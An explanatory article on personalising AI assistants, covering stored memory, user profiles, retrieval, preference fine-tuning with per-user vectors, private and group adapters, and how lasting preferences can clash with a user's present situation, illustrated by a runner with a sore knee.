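# Personalising AI assistants with user profiles and group personas: methods, effects on engagement, and the problem of combining lasting preferences with the present situation

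## What it means to personalise an assistant

Personalisation means changing an assistant's output for a given person by using information about that person or about people like them. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot hold conversations in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that generates text in response to text; a multimodal model also takes in images, audio, video or sensor data. Developers can personalise an assistant for one person, using a stored profile or a memory of earlier conversations, or for a kind of person, using a description that many users share. In their survey of the field, *Personalization of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Rossi and colleagues (2024) expect personalisation to make answers more relevant and users more satisfied. This is difficult to confirm because researchers use "engagement" to mean several different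 things, and because a person's usual preferences may not match what they need today.

### Changing the input or changing the weights

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and ordinary use does not change them. Within a conversation, the model can refer to earlier remarks only because the software gives it the exchange so far at every turn. A new conversation starts without that text. Anthropic's help page *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* describes the assistant Claude without memory as a "stateless chat interface".

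Zhang and colleagues write a model's output as Ŷ = M(X; θ), where X is the input to the model M and θ is its weights. If two people type the same words into the same model, the answers they get differ only by chance, unless the input also includes information about them or the weights have been adjusted for them. Every method of personalisation therefore changes the input or the weights.

Most commercial assistants with memory work by adding saved information to the model's input. When OpenAI began testing memory in ChatGPT in February 2024, the software developer Willison published the instruction behind it in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. The system prompt, which is text that OpenAI places ahead of the user's first message, described a tool named "bio". The model could send a note to this tool, and the software would add the note to the input of later conversations. Microsoft says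 its assistant Copilot also adds saved memories to the text that the model works from.

However, a model can take in only a limited amount of input at once. Google's Gemini 3 could accept a million tokens (words or pieces of words), and *Building Personal Intelligence* (Venkatachary, 2026) reports that one user's emails and photos often exceed this by orders of magnitude. Software therefore has to select what the model receives, and a poor selection can lead to a wrong answer.

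The other route is to train the model further on data from one person or group, or to attach an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour while the main weights stay fixed. In *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call further training a "more heavyweight intervention" than a memory store. Further training counts as personalisation only if it fits the model to particular people. OpenAI may use customers' chats to improve its models, for instance, but this isn't personalisation because it changes the weights for everyone.

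### Profiles, group personas and the assistant's own character

Researchers use the word "persona" for three things. One is a description of a single user, which is more clearly called a "user profile". A profile holds facts, stated preferences and inferences about one person, in words or in learned numbers. The user can write it, as with custom instructions, which OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* defines as direct guidance on what the assistant should know and how it should respond. Software can also compile it. In *Enabling Personalized Long-term Interactions in LLM-based Agents*, Westhäußer, Minker and Zepf (2025) start with an empty form, and a language model fills in age, interests, personality traits and preferred tone as the user talks.

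A group persona is a description, or a set of model adjustments, shared by many users judged to be alike. As an example, Zhang and colleagues contrast a persona for people who want answers that an elementary school pupil could follow with one for people who want material fit only for a PhD student in the subject. A group persona is useful in a cold start, when a system has little or no data on a new user, but the system then attributes to that user whatever it assumes about the group.

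"Persona" can also mean the assistant's own character, such as a cheerful coach or a terse librarian. Developers usually set this in the system prompt, and it may be the same for every user. It is not personalisation because it contains no information about the person asking, although much writing on "persona prompting" does not distinguish the two meanings.

Memory is information from earlier conversations that the software stores and gives to the model in later ones. It overlaps with the profile, and commercial products tend to blend the two. Westhäußer and colleagues keep them separate. In their design, memory consists of the latest exchanges in full, summaries of older ones and a searchable long-term store, while the profile is a short record of key facts.

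A lasting preference holds across many occasions, for months or more. The present context is what is particular to the moment: the task, the audience, the place, and the user's state and current aim. (Engineers also use "context" in a different sense, for all the text in a model's input, including old memories.) Zhang and colleagues and Westhäußer and colleagues both include context in their definitions of personalisation, alongside preferences and past interactions. Neither definition ranks these elements, so neither settles what an assistant should do when a lasting preference conflicts with the present context.

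### A runner with a sore knee

A runner plans her training with an assistant. Her profile records that she likes jokes and hard plans. Today she writes that her knee hurts. The assistant could give four kinds of answer, depending on what information it uses and how.

- A generic answer uses her message alone. It lists common causes of knee pain, suggests resting from whatever brings the pain on, and names the signs that call for a doctor, such as swelling or a knee that gives way. It has no particular reason to mention running.
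- A group-based answer adds a persona for amateur distance runners. It treats overuse as the likely cause, asks about weekly distance and worn shoes, and suggests cutting the mileage. A runner who loathes hard plans would get the same text.
- A profile-based answer applies her stored preferences as they stand. It opens with a joke about creaking knees and offers a tough session for tomorrow.
- A context-aware answer uses the parts of the profile that bear on the knee. Her hard plan matters as a possible cause of the pain, and her taste for such plans as a reason she might run through it. The answer asks when the pain began and how much she has run this week, takes running off the schedule for now, leaves out the jokes until the injury looks minor, and perhaps offers demanding exercise that spares the joint.

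The generic answer is safer than the profile-based one, though it draws on less information. The context-aware answer still uses the profile, but differently, which is harder than following the profile or ignoring it.

Google has acknowledged the milder form of this failure in its own product. Venkatachary's list of known faults in Gemini's personal features includes suggesting only running socks to a user who asks what socks to buy, because she has a marathon coming up. A user who loves coffee shops and asks for a trip to Australia may get an itinerary built around them. Applying a stored preference where the present context makes it irrelevant or inappropriate is usually called over-personalisation.

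### From stereotypes to chatbot memory

Computer scientists faced this problem long before language models. Rich (1979), in *User Modeling via Stereotypes*, described Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and suggested novels. The user typed a few words about himself, and these triggered "stereotypes", clusters of traits that Rich expected to occur together. The stereotype for a sports person rated the taste for thrills at 5 on a scale from −5 to 5, with a certainty of 700 out of 1,000. When stereotypes disagreed on a trait rated this way, Grundy took an average weighted by certainty, then revised it as the user accepted or rejected books. Rich distinguished long-term traits from short-term knowledge, such as the current topic or goal, and thought the two would probably need different techniques. She chose to study the long-term kind because others were already studying the short-term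 kind. To combine the two, Grundy looked for a piece of information first in the memory of the current dialogue, then in the user's file, then in its general knowledge. This rule works when the dialogue and the file contain different values for the same item. It would not help the runner, because her message is about a knee and her file is about training plans, so a lookup of her preferred difficulty would still return "hard".

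Rich returned to the subject in *Users are individuals* (1983), arguing that people often vary too much for one model of a typical user to suffice. By the time of Kobsa (1993), user modelling had spread from dialogue systems to tutoring, information retrieval and online help. Recommender systems then brought it to the general public, ranking films or products for each person from ratings, clicks and purchases. Zhang and colleagues observe that research on recommendation and research on personalised text developed largely separately. Personalisation came to chatbots late. OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024) announced a test of memory with a small share of users in February 2024, and in April 2025 the company let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations, not only saved notes. Google's Gemini began personalising from past chats in August 2025, with the setting on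 by default, according to the news site 9to5Google (2025), and 9to5Google (2026) reported that the feature was extended to free users outside Europe the following February. Anthropic brought memory to individual subscribers in October 2025, as Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* (2025) reported, and to free users in March 2026, according to Syracuse University.

### What the leading assistants offer in late 2026

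All four assistants named at the start now offer some form of memory. The table is based on the help pages of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. For Gemini, it uses Google's *Personal Intelligence* and Venkatachary's account.

| Assistant | Personal information it can use | Defaults and controls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | Past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files, and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region | Users can correct or delete remembered items, or open a temporary chat without personalisation |
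| Claude | Topics saved during chats, plus a separate memory for each project; on paid plans, a search of past chats | On by default for individual plans; users can switch it off for one chat |
| Gemini | Past chats and, where the user connects them, Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube | Connected apps off by default; users choose which to link |
| Copilot | Chats, Microsoft 365 work data, usage signals and profile information | Saving on by default; users can delete memories or turn saving off |

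Google was still adding controls in November. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a new page where users can see, edit and delete what Gemini has stored about them. The page is officially available to adults in the United States with a paid plan.

Companies are especially cautious about health information. By default, Claude does not save health topics to memory, though a user can opt in. OpenAI said in 2024 that it was steering ChatGPT away from storing health details unless asked, but it warns on its current help page that sensitive information can still appear in memory if the user shares it. Such limits protect privacy, but under Anthropic's default, Claude's memory could keep the runner's preference for hard plans and omit her knee injury. In a new chat next week, the assistant would have her lasting preference but not the reason to suspend it, unless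 she mentioned the injury again or asked for a search of her old chats.

### Engagement, motivation and benefit

Engagement is how much people use or attend to a system. Some studies measure it by behaviour, such as minutes spent, messages sent or return visits on later days. Others use people's ratings of how engaging a conversation was. Satisfaction is a separate rating of how content people are with the answer or the service. Motivation is the drive a person reports or shows to pursue a goal. It differs from use of the system, since the runner may be eager to train but seldom open the app. Benefit is what she gains outside the conversation, such as something learned or exercise done. In a five-day pilot, Westhäußer and colleagues asked about another measure, "perceived personalization", which is whether users feel that the system adapts to them.

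These measures can move in opposite directions. OpenAI says one purpose of memory is to reduce the time users spend repeating themselves. If it succeeds, the runner no longer has to explain her race date and weekly schedule, so she sends fewer messages per question. A researcher counting messages would record this intended improvement as a fall in engagement. The runner might also come back more often, in which case return visits would rise while messages per visit fell. Time spent is also unreliable, since Venkatachary says Gemini takes longer to answer questions that require personal data, so longer sessions may partly reflect waiting rather than attention. The profile-based answer to the sore knee is the worst case, because the joke pleases her and the tough session gets her to exercise, so satisfaction, motivation and exercise done all rise on the day she makes the injury worse.

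In 1979, Rich tested Grundy, a program that suggested books, with 23 people. When Grundy chose books using its model of the user, they called 102 suggestions good and 39 bad (72 per cent good). When it chose at random, they called 54 good and 60 bad (47 per cent). That is a large gap for so crude a model, but the ratings only measure whether a book sounded appealing, not whether anyone went on to read and enjoy it. Grundy also used the model to choose which features of each book to describe, whereas in the random condition it chose these at random too. Some of the 25-point difference may therefore come from more appealing descriptions rather than a better match between book and reader.

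## How a profile of one person is built and used

A developer can describe a user in the text that a model receives, fetch parts of the user's history when they are relevant to a request, or train a set of numbers on the user's choices and writing. Trained numbers tend to reduce the input text needed for each reply, but they make it harder for the user to see what the system has stored.

### A description in the prompt

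The simplest method is to add a description of the user to the system prompt. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote two such prompts for Meta's open Llama models. They used data from PRISM, an earlier study in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves and rated replies from 21 language models. The shorter prompt lists demographic facts such as age band, gender, education and employment, and averages 175 tokens. The longer one, which averages 581 tokens, adds the user's own statement of preferences and a summary by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o wrote the summary from the person's survey answers, written feedback, and chosen and rejected replies, and was instructed to infer preferences that the person had not stated.

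The published example concerns a retired man aged 55 to 64. In his own statement, he mentions only that people achieve more when they work together, which gives a model little useful information. GPT-4o's summary adds that he likes concise, neutral, factual answers and tends to reject wordy ones. This is more useful, and he could read and correct it. However, the instructions to GPT-4o included a sample profile of a "mature male" who values "collaborative principles", factuality and good grammar and dislikes negative language, and the finished profile has all of these traits. Kirk and colleagues may have based the sample on this man, or GPT-4o may have copied from it. A developer can't tell which from the summary alone and has to check it against the user's record.

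### Fetching past exchanges

A few hundred tokens cannot hold years of conversation. With retrieval, the software keeps past exchanges outside the model and fetches only a few for each request. An embedding model turns each stored text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. When a request arrives, the software turns it into a vector q in the same way and compares it with each stored vector m, usually by cosine similarity:

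cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q · m is the dot product (multiply the matching entries and add the results), and |q| and |m| are the lengths of the two vectors. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The software then puts the texts with the highest scores into the prompt.

In practice, vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the runner's message about her sore knee has the vector (3, 1). In the store, a note about a shin injury last spring has the vector (2, 1), and a note that she likes hard plans has the vector (1, 3).

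- Shin injury: (3×2 + 1×1) / (√10 × √5) = 0.99
- Hard plans: (3×1 + 1×3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.60

If the software fetches only one note, the model receives the one about the old injury but not the one about the user's liking for hard training, which may have caused the new injury. Cosine similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, so it can miss a note on another subject that the answer needs.

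The evidence that retrieval helps is mixed. Much of it comes from LaMP, a benchmark in which a model predicts what a particular person chose or wrote, such as the tag she gave a film or the headline she put on an article. *Retrieval Augmented Generation with Collaborative Filtering for Personalized Text Generation* (2025) reports that even randomly chosen history gave better results on LaMP than none, and that vector search beat BM25, a formula that scores texts by the keywords they share with the query, in most cases. Retrieval helped much less in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, the two past items that BM25 ranked highest. The model classified 50.7 per cent of items correctly, against 50.5 per cent with no history, and its average error in predicting product ratings rose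 from 0.45 to 0.55 on a five-point scale. Two items are probably too few to show a pattern, since classification accuracy rose to 57.5 per cent when the same model received the user's whole history.

### Keeping a memory up to date

A store that only grows will accumulate contradictions. If the runner says in March that she is training for a half marathon and in May that she has switched to a full one, a search for her race will find both statements. Software with managed memory therefore extracts facts worth keeping, merges duplicates, replaces what is out of date and deletes what the user no longer wants stored.

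In the design by Westhäußer and colleagues, a language model writes a short summary after every exchange. The software stores it with its vector, a timestamp, tags for the topic or the user's intent, and links to the five most closely related memories. Saving a new memory also updates those five, and a search that finds one memory also retrieves the ones linked to it. One model selects which parts of the memory to search and whether to consult the profile or the web, and another checks whether the results are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the first model searches again, using the second model's instructions on what to look for. A complex question takes at least four model calls before the user gets a reply, so this design needs more computation than a single search.

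Facts are hard to delete from such a system because they can be stored in several places. The runner's knee injury could appear in the recent dialogue, a summary, a long-term memory and her profile. If the software deletes it from only one of these, a later update could copy it back from another.

### Learning from the user's next message

Ordinary retrieval ranks memories only by how well they fit the request. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) describes VARS, a system that also learns which memories have helped a given user. It does not change the main model's weights, and it works in four steps.

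1. A small model reads the latest turns and writes "cards", each with a condition and an action, such as "solving algebra" and "show each step". In a test it caught 97.5 per cent of the preferences present, but only 37.7 per cent of what it extracted was correct. Hao and colleagues accept this because later steps filter the cards.
2. Preferences that apply everywhere, such as always replying in Chinese, go straight into the prompt, up to a limit of ten.
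3. For the rest, the software fetches 64 candidate cards by vector similarity, scores each one and puts the top three in the prompt.
4. The user's next message becomes a reward between −1 and 1. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" lower it, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" raise it.

The score in step 3 is s = s₀ + z · v. Here s₀ is another model's estimate of how relevant the card is to the request, v is the card's vector, and z is the user's vector, so z · v is a bonus for cards like those that have worked before. VARS combines lasting preferences with the present session by adding two vectors with fixed weights, z = 2z_L + 5z_S. The long-term part, z_L, carries over between sessions. The short-term part, z_S, has five times the learning rate, shrinks by a tenth each turn and returns to zero when a new session begins. After a better reward than usual, the software moves both parts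 towards the cards it used, and after a worse one it moves them away. It makes a smaller change when the cards fitted the request well but the user still complained, because the reply is then probably at fault.

In the evaluation, Llama-3.3-70B simulated all 60 users, with an average of 43 preferences each, through 60 sessions of maths and coding problems. Llama-3.1-8B was the assistant.

| Assistant | Problems solved | Sessions that ran out of turns | Tokens written by the user per session |
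| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 233 |
| Notes written after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 208 |
| Cards without user vectors | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188 |
| VARS | 55.2% | 26.4% | 194 |

VARS hardly changed how many problems the assistant solved, but the simulated users had to write less than they did with no memory or with notes. Its advantage over notes is modest. The drop in sessions that ran out of turns has a one-sided p-value of 0.046, which would exceed the usual 0.05 threshold in a two-sided test.

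The largest contrast is with the same system without user vectors, where 44.3 per cent of sessions ran out of turns. The long-term vector probably explains little of this difference, because its average length after 60 sessions was 0.0033. If the cards' vectors have a length of about one, as is common, it could shift a score by less than 0.01, which would only settle near-ties. The short-term vector may contribute more. In a smaller test with GPT-4o-mini, the full system solved 74 per cent of 150 problems and the version without vectors solved 70 per cent, a difference of six problems.

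Real users may also send weaker signals than simulated ones, since people write "thanks" out of politeness. Fetching the right card is not always enough. Hao and colleagues found that the 8B model often treated cards in its prompt as metadata instead of following them as instructions.

### Training on choices between replies

People can often pick the better of two replies without being able to say why. Preference fine-tuning uses these choices to change the model's weights. In a common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example contains a prompt, the reply a person preferred and the one they rejected. Training makes the preferred reply more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the starting model. The comparison with the frozen copy limits how far training moves the model from its original behaviour.

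Ordinary DPO ignores who made each choice. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, showed that when people disagree about the same pair of replies, the standard method amounts to a majority vote. They proposed personalised DPO (P-DPO), which trains a vector for each user along with the model. For one choice by user u, the loss (the number that training tries to make small) is:

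ℓ(u) = −log σ( β log [π(y₁ | x, u) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log [π(y₂ | x, u) / π₀(y₂ | x)] )

P-DPO minimises the average, over all the choices in the data, of:

α ℓ(u) + (1 − α) ℓ(u₀)

The symbols have these meanings:

- x is the prompt, y₁ the preferred reply and y₂ the rejected one.
- u is the user who made the choice, and u₀ is a generic user who stands for everyone.
- π(y | x, u) is the probability that the model in training gives to reply y for this prompt and user. π₀(y | x) is the probability under the frozen starting model, which has no information about the user.
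- σ is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- β sets how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. A higher value allows less drift.
- α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight goes to the individual and how much to the generic user.

Suppose training has doubled the probability of the preferred reply and halved that of the rejected one. With β = 0.5, the number inside σ is 0.5 log 2 − 0.5 log ½ = 0.69. The logistic function turns this into 0.67, and the loss is −log 0.67, or about 0.41. If neither probability had changed, the loss would have been 0.69.

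The model represents each user with a vector e = V·w. In the version that Kirk and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B, V holds ten components shared by all users, and w holds ten weights specific to one user, so e = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₁₀V₁₀. Each component is a block of ten vectors of the kind the model uses to represent tokens, so e also consists of ten such vectors, called soft tokens. The software places them before the prompt, and the model processes them like ordinary tokens, although they don't correspond to any words. Training adjusts V, every user's w and an adapter on the model together. Because all users share V, each additional user adds only ten numbers.

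Kirk and colleagues set both α and β to 0.5, so each choice counts equally for the person who made it and for the generic user. The second term matters in a cold start, when a new user has no weights of her own and the system gives her the generic vector instead. If she has described herself in words, Li and colleagues' version can add that text to the generic vector.

Li and colleagues first tested P-DPO on summaries of Reddit posts, using preferences they assigned to the annotators. Seven annotators always preferred the longer summary and three always preferred the shorter one. The trained model wrote long summaries for the seven and nothing for the other three. No real reader wants an empty reply, but it was the correct solution given the data, in which the three always preferred the shorter summary and there was no minimum length.

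In a second test, GPT-4 supplied the choices of six invented users and also judged the results. On average, it preferred P-DPO's replies to the starting model's 89 per cent of the time. P-DPO also won 70 per cent of comparisons when the starting model's prompt stated the user's preference, so for this 7-billion-parameter model, examples of choices worked better than a plain statement. A third test used the real choices in PRISM, but GPT-4o judged the replies in the role of the users. P-DPO won 62 to 66 per cent of 76 comparisons with ordinary DPO, depending on the version. When Kirk and colleagues asked 530 of the real participants, the advantage over ordinary DPO was small.

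Other researchers derive the user's vector from past behaviour. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), for example, describes TAP-PER, a system that uses the user's full history without a separate search step.

### One adapter for each person

A private adapter alters the calculations inside the model, so it can change the model's behaviour more than soft tokens, which only add to the input. LoRA, the usual kind, leaves a weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, BA. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it has about 16.8 million entries, while a B with eight columns and an A with eight rows have 65,536 between them. The number of columns in B is called the rank, and a higher rank can capture more detail.

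The standard version is "One PEFT Per User" (OPPU), where PEFT stands for parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The developer first trains one adapter on everyone's data, so that the model learns the task, and then trains a private adapter on each person's data. Leaving out scaling factors, the weights for one user are W₀ + BA + B_u A_u, where W₀ is the base model's weights, BA is the shared adapter and B_u A_u is the user's private adapter.

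Private adapters take up a lot of space. *PLUME* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind P-DPO) used rank-64 adapters on the open model Mistral-7B. Each user's adapter had 168 million parameters and took up 0.625 gigabytes, so a million users would need 625 terabytes. PLUME's own method puts a small matrix for each user between the shared matrices B and A and adds a few light corrections. This cut the count to 11.4 million parameters per user, or 3.7 million in the most compact version, with similar scores on most tasks. Large adapters can also hurt performance, because one person's writing is a small training set and the adapter may overfit to it. When the model wrote abstracts, scores peaked with private corrections of rank 4 and fell at higher ranks.

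Some of the apparent benefit of personalisation in these tests comes from the model learning the task. On product reviews, PLUME's evaluation measured how many words the model's text shared with the review the person wrote, on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained model scored 0.340, the adapter shared by everyone 0.388, and the private adapter 0.442. Nearly half of the gain therefore came from training that used no information about the individual. Retrieval without any training scored 0.339, below the shared adapter.

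Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, examined what a private adapter learns. They trained one adapter for each of 150 volunteers on the web pages in that person's Google search history, using Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model. Each adapter made unseen pages from its owner's history easier to predict. The probability of each token rose by about 46 per cent on average, compared with about 31 per cent for pages from other people's histories, so most of the gain was general and a smaller part was personal.

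The volunteers had also answered 36 multiple-choice general-knowledge questions. On the main measure, a volunteer's adapter did not make the model choose that person's answers more often. Where the person had been wrong, the adapter made the model less likely to choose the same wrong answer. The adapters reflected the subject matter of what people had read but not what they had failed to learn, which is what a tutor most needs to know.

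Training is slow as well. In the test by Tan and colleagues, each private adapter took about 20 seconds to train, and the developer has to repeat this as the user changes. Their alternative is a hypernetwork, a second network that takes in a summary of the user and a few past items and outputs the adapter's weights in 0.57 seconds. The hypernetwork needs about seven and a half hours of training, so it saves time overall only after about 1,450 users. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) replaces the private adapter with a compact "user code".

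### Comparing the costs

Tan and colleagues ran most of these methods on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, with up to 200 test users for each task. Accuracy in the table below is an average over three classification tasks. Text overlap measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how closely the model's writing matches what the person wrote.

| Method | Accuracy | Text overlap | Time per reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
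| No personal information | 50.5% | 0.207 | 32 ms |
| Adapter shared by everyone | 52.2% | 0.214 | 31 ms |
| Two retrieved items | 50.7% | 0.216 | 45 ms |
| Summary of the user | 56.5% | 0.214 | 67 ms |
| Whole history in the prompt | 57.5% | 0.224 | 462 ms |
| Private adapter | 56.8% | 0.221 | 36 ms |
| Adapter from the hypernetwork | 58.0% | 0.244 | 40 ms |

Four methods are within two percentage points of each other in accuracy, so speed may matter more than accuracy in choosing between them. Putting the whole history in the prompt works about as well as a private adapter but takes 13 times as long per reply. The ranking also depends on the users. When Tan and colleagues tested the methods on people unlike those in the training data, the private adapter's accuracy fell to 52.8 per cent, slightly below that of the model with no personal information (53.2 per cent).

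These scores come from records of real people's behaviour, not from tests with live users, and a model scores higher when its output matches what someone did before. The model tested was also small, and newer ones have long since overtaken it. Small models are often poor at following preferences in a prompt, as Hao and colleagues saw, so such tests may underestimate the methods that rely on text.

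The methods differ more clearly in what they demand of the user and the developer.

| Method | Data needed | Cost per reply | Inspection and deletion | Cold start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Description in the prompt | A few facts or statements; past conversations for a summary | 175 to 581 extra tokens in the test by Kirk and colleagues | The user can read, edit and delete it | Works once the user has answered a few questions |
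| Retrieval or managed memory | Past exchanges | A search plus the fetched text; upkeep adds model calls | Entries are readable, but copies may survive elsewhere | Nothing to fetch at first |
| User vector (P-DPO) | Choices between pairs of replies | Ten soft tokens | Unreadable; deleting it leaves the shared training in place | Generic vector |
| Private adapter | Enough of the user's writing to train on | Little extra time, but a large file to store and load | Unreadable; the developer can delete the file | None until training; a hypernetwork needs only a profile |

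Although people cannot read a profile stored as an adapter's weights, Tan and colleagues warn that someone who obtained the adapter might be able to infer sensitive facts about the user from them. Deleting the user's adapter removes that risk but does not undo the first stage of training, in which the user's data helped train the adapter shared by all users. The same is true of P-DPO, where each person's choices also train the shared components and the model itself.

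The methods also differ in how they handle a changed preference. If the runner gives up hard training for good, she can correct a written profile by editing one line. With P-DPO, she would have to make new choices between replies, and the developer would have to retrain her weights. With a private adapter, the new training data would have to outweigh years of messages in which she asked for hard plans.

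## How group personas are built and how they compare with individual profiles

Learning from a person's choices or writing takes data, and most people supply little. In *PROPER*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) counted an average of 48,000 tokens per user in LaMP, the benchmark of people's choices and writing, compared with more than a million for learning a task. The most active tenth of users supplied 85 per cent of the data. A developer can make up the shortfall with data from similar people. For example, a developer can learn more about how runners like their advice from a thousand amateur runners than from one runner's first week, but an assistant that relies on the group's data starts by treating that runner as typical.

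### How much weight the group should get

Statisticians call the usual compromise partial pooling. Suppose that the members of a group prefer answers of 200 words on average, and that a new user's first four choices average 80 words. The best estimate of her preference lies somewhere between, and its position depends on two variances. The variance between users, τ², is 1,600, so members' own averages typically differ from 200 by about 40 words. The variance within a user, σ², is 3,600, so one person's choices typically vary by about 60 words. After n choices, her own data get the weight

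w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

and the group average gets the rest. With four choices, w = 4 × 1,600 / (4 × 1,600 + 3,600) = 0.64, and the estimate is 0.64 × 80 + 0.36 × 200, or about 123 words. If her average stays at 80, the estimate moves towards it as she makes more choices.

| Choices so far | Weight on her own data | Estimated preference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.31 | 163 words |
| 4 | 0.64 | 123 words |
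| 20 | 0.90 | 92 words |

The group's influence is therefore greatest in a cold start and fades without anyone having to decide when to drop it. But the formula assumes that she belongs to the group. Only about one member in 60 would average this far from 200 words over four choices, so the developer should also suspect that she is in the wrong group. The formula also treats all variation in her choices as noise. If she picks 40-word answers on her phone and 120-word answers at her desk, her average is 80, and after four choices she gets 123 words in both places.

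### Demographic descriptions in the prompt

The easiest group persona to build is a line of demographic facts in the system prompt, like the shorter of the two prompts in PRISM-X. It requires no training. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) identifies nine common types of these prompts, which may describe the same person as "a Hispanic woman", list her attributes one by one, or just call her "Ms. Garcia".

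Most of the evidence on whether demographic facts help comes from tests in which a model predicts a person's answers or actions. These facts seem to help only when the model has little other information about the person. In *ExpertIVS* (2026), which simulates individuals' values, removing demographics barely changed accuracy when the model had direct evidence of a person's values (90.8 per cent with demographics, 90.5 without). When the model lacked that evidence, removing demographics lowered accuracy from 57.4 to 54.8 per cent. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) reports that descriptions of people's values gave consistently smaller errors than descriptions of their demographics.

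Demographic facts can also change a model's output without improving it. *What Personal Information Improves LLM-Based Next-Location Prediction?* (2026) describes a test on 1,000 predictions of where a person would go next. Adding demographic attributes changed the top prediction in 27.9 per cent of cases, but accuracy rose by only 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using someone else's attributes lowered accuracy by 4.8 points. Correct attributes brought no detectable benefit even when the model had no record of the person's movements.

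### Personas inferred from choices

A developer can instead ask why someone might prefer one reply to another. In *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads a question and two replies, then describes in one sentence a user who would prefer a given reply. It does this for both the reply people chose and the one they rejected. For a question about taking brownies to a cake sale, the chosen reply is shorter and suits people who value simplicity, while the rejected one adds advice on packaging and suits practical people. The model is told to describe needs, interests and personality, and to avoid attributes such as race.

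GPT-4o checked the personas by predicting which reply each imagined user would prefer. It picked the intended reply for 91 per cent of the personas written by Llama-3.1-405B. Three doctoral students found the personas for rejected replies about as plausible as those for chosen replies, though likely to fit fewer people. An ordinary preference dataset shows only that the replies these people prefer were rejected.

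Balepur and colleagues then trained the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B on questions with the inferred personas attached. They compared it with a model trained on the same choices without personas, giving both a persona at test time. A judge model rated the persona-trained model's replies better tailored in 46 per cent of comparisons and worse in 27 per cent, with the rest tied. The advantage was larger for less common needs. The judge model's ratings matched those of two of the researchers only 62 per cent of the time, so a further test with eight students, who wrote 144 personas of their own, is useful support. The students rated the persona-trained model's replies clearly better tailored on one set of questions and slightly better on another. The model also followed personas it should have ignored, and could produce biased or inaccurate text to suit them.

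### Clusters and successive corrections

Software can also form groups without describing them in words. CARD, a system by Song, Wu and colleagues (2026), turns each user's history into a vector. It then groups the vectors using k-means, which divides them into a fixed number of clusters by assigning each vector to the nearest cluster centre. CARD trains one LoRA adapter per cluster on the members' combined writing. A new user joins the nearest cluster straight away.

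CARD then learns how each person departs from the cluster. For each past request, the preferred example is what the user wrote, and the rejected example is what the cluster's adapter writes for the same request. Because both cover the same subject, the difference between them should be mostly style. The system stores this difference as 128 numbers per user, against millions for a private adapter, and uses them when the model picks each token:

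new scores = cluster scores + β U(z ⊙ λ)

The cluster scores are the adapted model's ratings of the possible next tokens. The vector z summarises the model's current state, λ holds the user's 128 numbers, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The matrix U, which all users share, converts the result into a change in each token's score, and β sets the strength of that change. When Song and colleagues set β too high, style overwhelmed content and quality fell sharply.

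PROPER, the system by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, has three levels and lets a user belong partly to several groups. Leaving out scaling factors and a later reweighting of the groups, one user's weights are

W = W₀ + P + (ω₁G₁ + … + ω_kG_k) + U_u

W₀ is the original model, P the shared adapter and U_u the private adapter, as in OPPU, and G₁ to G_k are the group adapters. A small network, the router, sets the group weights ω from the user's vector and the current text. Training freezes each level before starting the next, so the group adapters learn only what the shared, population-wide adapter missed, and the private adapter learns only what the group adapters missed. Training also penalises the router for giving different users the same mix, since the group adapters could otherwise become nearly identical.

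Both teams measured the contribution of each part on LaMP, CARD with Qwen3-8B and PROPER with the older Llama-2-7B.

| System and task | Neither part | Group part only | Group and individual parts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CARD, headlines (word overlap) | 0.146 | 0.148 | 0.218 |
| CARD, tweets (word overlap) | 0.497 | 0.498 | 0.521 |
| PROPER, headlines (word overlap) | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.214 |
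| PROPER, tweets (word overlap) | 0.528 | 0.533 | 0.543 |
| PROPER, film tags (accuracy) | 0.593 | 0.701 | 0.747 |
| PROPER, product ratings (error, lower is better) | 0.250 | 0.196 | 0.178 |

Grouping users accounted for most of the gain on film tags and ratings but almost none on writing. This may be because tastes and rating habits fall into a few common types, while the wording of a headline is more personal. Word overlap may not capture the full benefit for writing, though, because human raters scored headlines from CARD's cluster adapters 73 per cent higher for personal fit than those from the plain model. Some of that difference may come from training on headline writing rather than from the grouping, since CARD, unlike PROPER, has no separate stage for learning the task.

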